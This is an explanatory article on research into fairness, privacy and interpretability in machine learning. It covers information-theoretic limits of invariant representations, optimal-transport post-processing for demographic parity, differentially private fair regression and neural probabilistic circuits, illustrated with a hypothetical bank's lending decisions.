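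They tested nine methods on two datasets. On the Adult census data, the task was to predict income while hiding sex, age or education. On UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 face photographs, the task was to predict gender while hiding age or ethnicity. The calculated guarantees held for every method that learns a representation, and no method combined strong protection with full accuracy. Ordinary training and principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, protected the attributes least. Several adversarial methods protected them well, but two of these lost much accuracy when the weight on privacy was large. Gradient reversal, the technique behind DANN, was more stable.

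Two of the nine methods used differential privacy, which makes a different promise. A randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) is in S)

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1, so an observer of the output learns little about whether that person was in the data. This guarantee holds whatever else the observer knows. But the observer can still infer the person's attributes from general patterns in the population.

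In the experiments, both differentially private methods could lose much more accuracy than the others. They added either so much noise that the useful information disappeared along with the sensitive attribute, or so little that both remained. One of them, local differential privacy, did hide the attributes well. It adds noise to each person's record before release, which obscures age along with everything else. The comparison favors the adversarial methods because they had to hide only one attribute, and differential privacy was not designed for that task.

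### One map for all the cases

*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) applies one measure, mutual information, to fairness, privacy and domain shift. I(Y;Z) is the number of bits of uncertainty about the target Y that the representation Z removes. Each representation is a point on an "information plane," with I(Y;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(A;Z) on the vertical axis. A constant representation sits at the bottom left because it contains no information about Y or A. The ideal representation would sit at the bottom right corner, with all the information about Y and none about A, but this is impossible unless Y and A are independent.

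How close can a fully invariant representation come? If both labels are binary and the input determines Y and A exactly, the most it can keep is

H(Y) − Δ × H(A)

where H is entropy and Δ is the base-rate gap.

The bank example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose each man has a position on a scale from 0 to 1, with the 80 percent who would repay placed at random below 0.8 and the rest at random above it. The women are placed in the same way, with the dividing line at 0.6. Both sexes are then spread evenly over the scale, so a lender can't infer sex from position. Everyone below 0.6 will repay and everyone above 0.8 will default. In between, the men repay and the women default, so a lender who can't see sex is as uncertain about repayment as about sex. A fifth of the applicants fall in that range, so the loss is 0.2 × H(A). No invariant representation can lose less, according to the theorem.

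For the Adult data, H(Y) is about 0.80 bits, H(A) is about 0.91 and Δ is 0.197. A representation that hides sex completely can therefore keep at most about 0.62 of the 0.80 bits of information about income.

Unlike the joint error, the formula weights each group by its size. H(A) is largest when the groups are equal in size, so the minimum loss shrinks as their sizes become more unequal. For domain shift, the paper applies the result to models trained on several labeled domains for use in an unseen one. In that setting, the bound applies to the average loss on the training domains, not to the loss on the unseen domain.

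On Adult, the measured representations were far below the ceiling. An ordinary neural network kept 0.216 bits about income and 0.092 about sex, and adversarial training reduced these to 0.202 and 0.068. Zhao and colleagues conclude that all four methods they tried were strictly suboptimal. But the ceiling assumes that the census answers determine income exactly, which is hard to believe for answers such as age and education. Even the ordinary network, which did not have to maintain invariance, missed almost three quarters of the 0.80 bits. Much of the gap may therefore be due to uninformative inputs rather than poor methods.

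### Partial invariance

In his thesis, Zhao had left open how much accuracy a model can keep if it has to hide A only approximately. For regression, where Y and A are numbers, the 2022 paper answers this with a formula. Let ρ be the correlation between Y and A, and let α be the share of A's variance that Z may still explain. For α between 0 and ρ², the share of Y's variance that Z can explain is at most

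(|ρ| × √α + √((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)))²

If A and Y have a correlation of 0.5, a Z that is completely invariant to A can explain at most 75 percent of Y's variance. Letting Z explain 1 percent of A's variance raises that limit to 83 percent, and letting it explain 5 percent raises it to 91 percent, so the limit falls much faster as the last traces of A are removed.

This is the exact frontier under a regularity condition, which holds if the features in the regression follow a Gaussian distribution. The authors conjecture that the condition holds more widely. Without it, the formula is still an upper limit, but perhaps no representation reaches it. Training can also fall far short of the limit. On data about law students, the minimum loss from hiding gender completely was less than 3 percent of the variance in undergraduate grades. Adversarial training lost about 18 percent of the variance that an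 ordinary network had explained, and it still left some information about gender.

For classification, the paper finds the two ends of the frontier but not the curve between them. On Adult, the representation at one end hides sex completely and loses about 0.18 bits of information about income. The one at the other end keeps everything about income and reveals 0.037 bits about sex. An engineer can reach any point on the straight line between them by randomly choosing, for each person, which of the two representations to release. Halfway along, this reveals about 0.018 bits about sex and loses about 0.09 bits about income. The line is only an inner bound, so better tradeoffs may exist.

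## How does he propose to correct models that are already trained?

The adversarial methods in Zhao's earlier papers build fairness into a model during training, so a bank that wants a different fairness rule has to retrain the model. Post-processing changes only the trained model's outputs. In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, Xian and Zhao (2024) recommend it when retraining is too expensive or impossible. For example, a bank that rents a large model from a vendor may see the model's scores but be unable to change the model.

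In principle, post-processing loses no accuracy compared with other ways of making a classifier fair. If the scores are the true probabilities of repayment, the best possible fair classifier is a post-processed version of them. For imperfect scores, the evidence is mixed. Xian and Zhao cite a 2017 paper that constructs cases where training with a fairness constraint does better, and a 2024 study by Cruz and Hardt where post-processing gave better tradeoffs on real data.

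In 2025 Zhao received a CAREER award, an NSF grant for early-career faculty, for a project on "Efficient and Trustworthy Machine Learning via Post-Processing." Adams reports funding of $600,000 through July 2030, although a grant listing that reproduces the abstract gives "up to $475K." The NSF abstract describes three thrusts:

- group fairness, with a single account of the tradeoffs between demographic parity, equalized odds and accuracy
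- generalization across tasks and domains, particularly under distribution shift
- data attribution, which explains a model's prediction by tracing it to the training examples behind it

Zhao's papers on group fairness show how the approach works in detail.

### Fairness as a transport problem

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the bank, and its model gives each applicant a score, the estimated probability of repayment. The scores are accurate, so 90 percent of the people who score 0.9 repay.

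| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 30 |

The base rates are again 80 and 60 percent. Without a fairness rule, the bank makes the fewest mistakes by approving everyone who scores above 0.5, which means 90 men and 70 women. It can expect to be wrong about 14 men and 22 women, a joint error of 36 percent.

In *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) treat each decision as a move along a line from 0 to 1. Each applicant starts at their score. Refusing an applicant moves them to 0, and approving them moves them to 1. The distance moved is the chance that the decision is a mistake. For example, approving an applicant who scores 0.9 moves them 0.1, and the bank is wrong to approve such people 10 percent of the time. The expected number of mistakes in a group is therefore the total distance its members move.

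Demographic parity requires the same share of each group to end up at 1. Finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another is an optimal-transport problem, and its cost is the Wasserstein distance, W, which also appears in Zhao's regression bound. With r₀ and r₁ for the two groups' score distributions, and w₀ and w₁ for their shares of the population,

minimum error = the smallest value, over all q, of w₀ × W(r₀, q) + w₁ × W(r₁, q)

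Here q is the common split between approvals and refusals. The best q is a kind of average of the two score distributions, known as a barycenter.

In the example, the best common approval rate is 80 percent. To reach it, the bank refuses the ten men who score 0.6. Each refusal adds 0.2 expected mistakes, because the chance of being wrong rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The bank also approves ten of the thirty women who score 0.2, chosen at random, and each approval adds 0.6. Parity therefore raises the joint error by 8 points, from 36 to 44 percent. Zhao and Gordon's theorem shows only that the joint error must be at least 20 percent, and the model's error was already higher than that before correction. The transport formula gives the actual minimum, and therefore the accuracy lost to parity, which practitioners want to know.

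If the bank tolerates a difference of 10 points between the two approval rates, it has to refuse only the ten men, which adds 2 points of joint error. Removing the remaining 10 points of difference adds another 6.

Equal base rates no longer guarantee that parity can be reached without losing accuracy. Suppose every applicant under 30 scores 0.6, while 60 percent of older applicants score 1 and the rest score 0. Both base rates are 60 percent, but the most accurate rule approves all the younger applicants and only 60 percent of the older ones. Parity then adds 8 points to the joint error, because the bank has to refuse 40 percent of the younger applicants. The increase is certain to be zero only if the two groups have the same distribution of scores.

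To apply the theory, the bank trains an ordinary model and collects its scores for a sample of applicants whose sex it knows. It then solves a linear program, a standard optimization problem, to find the target approval rates and the optimal transport plan together. Finally, it converts the plan into a threshold for each group, so that the rule also works for scores that did not occur in the sample. The correction needs no repayment records, so the bank can use all of them to train the model.

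Parity depends only on how the scores are distributed, so the corrected model can satisfy it even if the scores are wrong. Wrong scores do reduce accuracy, but for a yes-or-no decision, the error exceeds the lowest error a fair model can achieve by at most twice the average mistake in the scores. The fairness guarantee is weaker when samples are small, and it depends most on how many samples the smallest group has.

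Xian and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including census records of about 1.6 million people and a set of short biographies used to identify people's occupations. The method reached lower disparity and lost less accuracy than FairProjection, the only earlier post-processing method they knew of that could handle many groups and classes. Some disparity remained with five racial groups and five income brackets, which they attribute mainly to a shortage of data. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban later used the method as a baseline for their own in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints* (2024).

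### When the sensitive attribute is unknown

In the example, the bank ends up with a threshold of 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women, so it refuses a man who scores 0.7 and approves a woman with the same score. Apart from any legal objection, the bank can do this only if it knows each applicant's sex when it decides.

Xian and Zhao's algorithm, LinearPost, can replace that knowledge with a prediction. A second model estimates the probability that an applicant is a man or a woman, and the bank averages the thresholds accordingly:

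threshold = Pr(man | application) × men's threshold + Pr(woman | application) × women's threshold

The algorithm would compute new thresholds for this setting, but the old ones can illustrate the rule. An applicant who is 70 percent likely to be a woman faces a threshold of 0.38, and one who is 70 percent likely to be a man faces 0.62. If both score 0.5, the bank approves the first and refuses the second. A man whose application resembles those of most women gets the lower threshold. The method aims for equal rates across groups, but it can treat members of the same group quite differently.

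For problems with more than two answers, LinearPost chooses the answer y with the lowest value of

risk(x, y) + the sum over groups k of Pr(group k | x) × w(y, k)

The risk is the chance that y is wrong for input x. The weights w, which come from a linear program, lower or raise the penalty on an answer for each group. If the groups are men and women, the result is demographic parity. If the engineers divide the groups further by true label, into men who would repay, men who would default and so on, the same program enforces equalized odds.

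A poor group predictor can make the corrected model much less accurate, especially when the bank tolerates little disparity. Xian and Zhao show this with a constructed example. Suppose the bank has equally many male and female applicants, and one question on the application reveals exactly who will repay: 52.5 percent of the men and 47.5 percent of the women. A perfect model has a disparity of 5 points, the most the bank tolerates, so it needs no correction. But suppose the group predictor puts the chance that a repayer is a man at 55 percent instead of 52.5. The algorithm then calculates a disparity of 10 points and has to halve it, for instance by refusing half of all the applicants who would repay, which raises the error rate from zero to 25 percent.

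Calibrating the group predictor on additional labeled data would prevent this. The fairness guarantee holds if the predictor is right on average among applicants with the same risk scores and predicted group probabilities, even if it is wrong about individuals. In the experiments, calibration often improved fairness or accuracy, though not consistently.

Xian and Zhao compared LinearPost with four other methods on Adult, COMPAS, the larger census dataset and the biographies, without giving any of them the sensitive attribute at prediction time. LinearPost had the best tradeoffs among the post-processing methods in most cases. Methods that enforce fairness during training could be more accurate, but they usually could not get disparity as low. This is probably because training a classifier against an adversary is unstable, whereas a solver can find the exact optimum of a linear program.

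The correction was also fast. Enforcing demographic parity took 0.6 seconds on Adult and 39 seconds on the biographies, which have 28 occupations. Enforcing equalized odds on the biographies, which involves 3,136 constraints, took 47 minutes. These times exclude training the underlying predictors.

The method also generally needs some randomness to achieve exact parity, so two people with identical applications may get different answers. A bank that wants to raise or lower its overall approval rate has to redo the correction, because moving the thresholds breaks the fairness guarantee. And if fairness must hold for every combination of several attributes, the number of groups grows exponentially, so five yes-or-no attributes produce 32 groups.

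### Adding privacy

To equalize two groups' outputs, the algorithm needs precise statistics about each group, but differential privacy allows only noisy ones. Exact fairness on the training data is incompatible with differential privacy unless the model gives everyone the same prediction. A private algorithm that can produce a certain model from one dataset can also produce it from a dataset with one person changed, on which the model is no longer exactly fair. In *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024), Xian, Li and colleagues therefore settle for approximate fairness with high probability.

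Their algorithm corrects models that predict a number. It builds on a result by Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), who showed in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* that, for squared error, the best fair predictions follow the barycenter of the groups' original prediction distributions. Suppose a bank predicts its loss on each loan, and the median prediction is $2,000 for men and $3,000 for women. If the groups are equally large, the median man and the median woman both get the barycenter's median, $2,500. The same averaging applies at every other rank.

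The private version of the algorithm divides the range of predictions into k bins, counts the people from each group in each bin, and adds random noise to every count. The noise can make some counts negative, so the algorithm then converts them into valid distributions. It uses these to compute a common target distribution and, for each group, the transport plan that reaches the target while changing predictions the least. To correct a new prediction, the algorithm finds its bin and uses the plan for that person's group to move it to another bin, sometimes at random.

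Only the histogram uses people's records directly. Every later step uses the noisy counts, so the whole correction is differentially private. This protects the people whose data the bank used for the correction, but it protects the people in the original training data only if the bank also trained the underlying model privately.

The number of bins has opposite effects on accuracy and fairness. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the additional error from the correction is at most

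√(k/n) + k/(nε) + 1/k

where n is the number of people and ε is the privacy parameter. The terms come from the limited sample, the privacy noise and the rounding of predictions to the middle of a bin. More bins reduce the rounding but increase the other two errors. Rounding does not affect fairness, so fewer bins are always better for it. With a single bin, everyone gets the same prediction, which is perfectly fair and nearly useless.

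Xian and colleagues tried this on the records of 21,983 law school applicants, with undergraduate grade average as the target and race as the sensitive attribute. A single bin gave a mean squared error of 0.677, or a typical error of about 0.8 on a scale from 1 to 4. With strong privacy (ε = 0.1), 60 bins were worse than 36 at almost every level of fairness. Much of the smallest racial group's histogram was noise, which helps to explain this result. The typical noise in each count was 20 people, while the group had 628 people in the training data, or about 17 per bin with 36 bins and 10 per bin with 60.

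Weakening the privacy requirement changed the results little unless there were very many bins. The experiments measure only the accuracy lost through the correction, because Xian and colleagues used the applicants' true grades in place of a model's predictions. They also chose the bins and the fairness tolerance by trying many settings. A bank that did this with its own data could leak private information through its choice of settings, unless its method of choosing also protected privacy.

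### From small models to language models

The NSF abstract describes post-processing as scalable to large language models and includes plans for tests in LMFlow, an open-source framework for such models. The fairness papers provide only indirect evidence that it scales. Their largest model is BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, and its task was to choose one occupation from a fixed list. LinearPost needs a probability for each possible answer, but a chatbot that writes a paragraph of advice has no short list of answers. Engineers would first have to decide what equal treatment means for such text.

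Post-training, another of Zhao's interests, changes the language model itself, unlike post-processing. The Siebel School of Computing and Data Science lists an Outstanding Paper Award for Zhao at EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language processing, but does not name the paper.

### Models that people can inspect

Zhao's other 2025 award, $500,000 from the NSF for September 2025 to August 2028, supports work on building models that are interpretable from the start. The CAREER project would instead use data attribution to explain a model after training. *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which Zhao co-wrote, takes the first approach and warns that explanations added after training are often unreliable, because they may only loosely match what the model does. This criticism concerns methods that approximate a model with a simpler one, so it does not apply directly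 to data attribution.

A neural probabilistic circuit has two parts. A neural network looks at an image and estimates its attributes, such as the color, shape and symbol of a traffic sign. A probabilistic circuit, the type of model from the other half of Zhao's thesis, then works out how likely each kind of sign is, given those attributes. The two parts combine as follows:

Pr(class | image) = the sum, over all combinations of attributes, of Pr(class | attributes) × Pr(attributes | image)

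Suppose the network gives a probability of 90 percent that a sign is red, 95 percent that it is round and 80 percent that it has a slash. If "no entry" signs are exactly those with all three attributes, the model gives "no entry" a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 68 percent. An engineer can see that the slash is the main source of doubt and calculate how the answer would change if its probability were higher. The model can also show which combination of attributes contributed most to its answer.

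Engineers first train the network to recognize the attributes. They then either learn the circuit from data or write known rules into it by hand, and adjust both parts together. The circuit gives exact answers quickly, but the sum over attribute combinations can become long, since three attributes with ten values each have 1,000 combinations.

The formula depends on two assumptions. The attributes must contain everything in the image that matters for the class, and they must be independent of one another once the image is known. Chen and colleagues call these assumptions mild. That is plausible for traffic signs, which people designed to be told apart by a few features, but less so for loan applications, where a short list of attributes could easily omit something that affects repayment.

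Chen and colleagues prove that the whole model's error is at most a weighted sum of the errors of its two parts. If both parts are accurate, the whole model must be too, and improving either part lowers the bound. Unlike Zhao's fairness theorems, this result is an upper bound on error, so it does not establish whether interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy.

The evidence on that loss of accuracy comes from experiments with four image datasets. The circuits outperformed three other models that predict through human-readable concepts, and Chen and colleagues describe the results as "competitive even with those of end-to-end black-box models." They present this as a balance between interpretability and performance, and do not claim that the circuits match a black-box network on every task.
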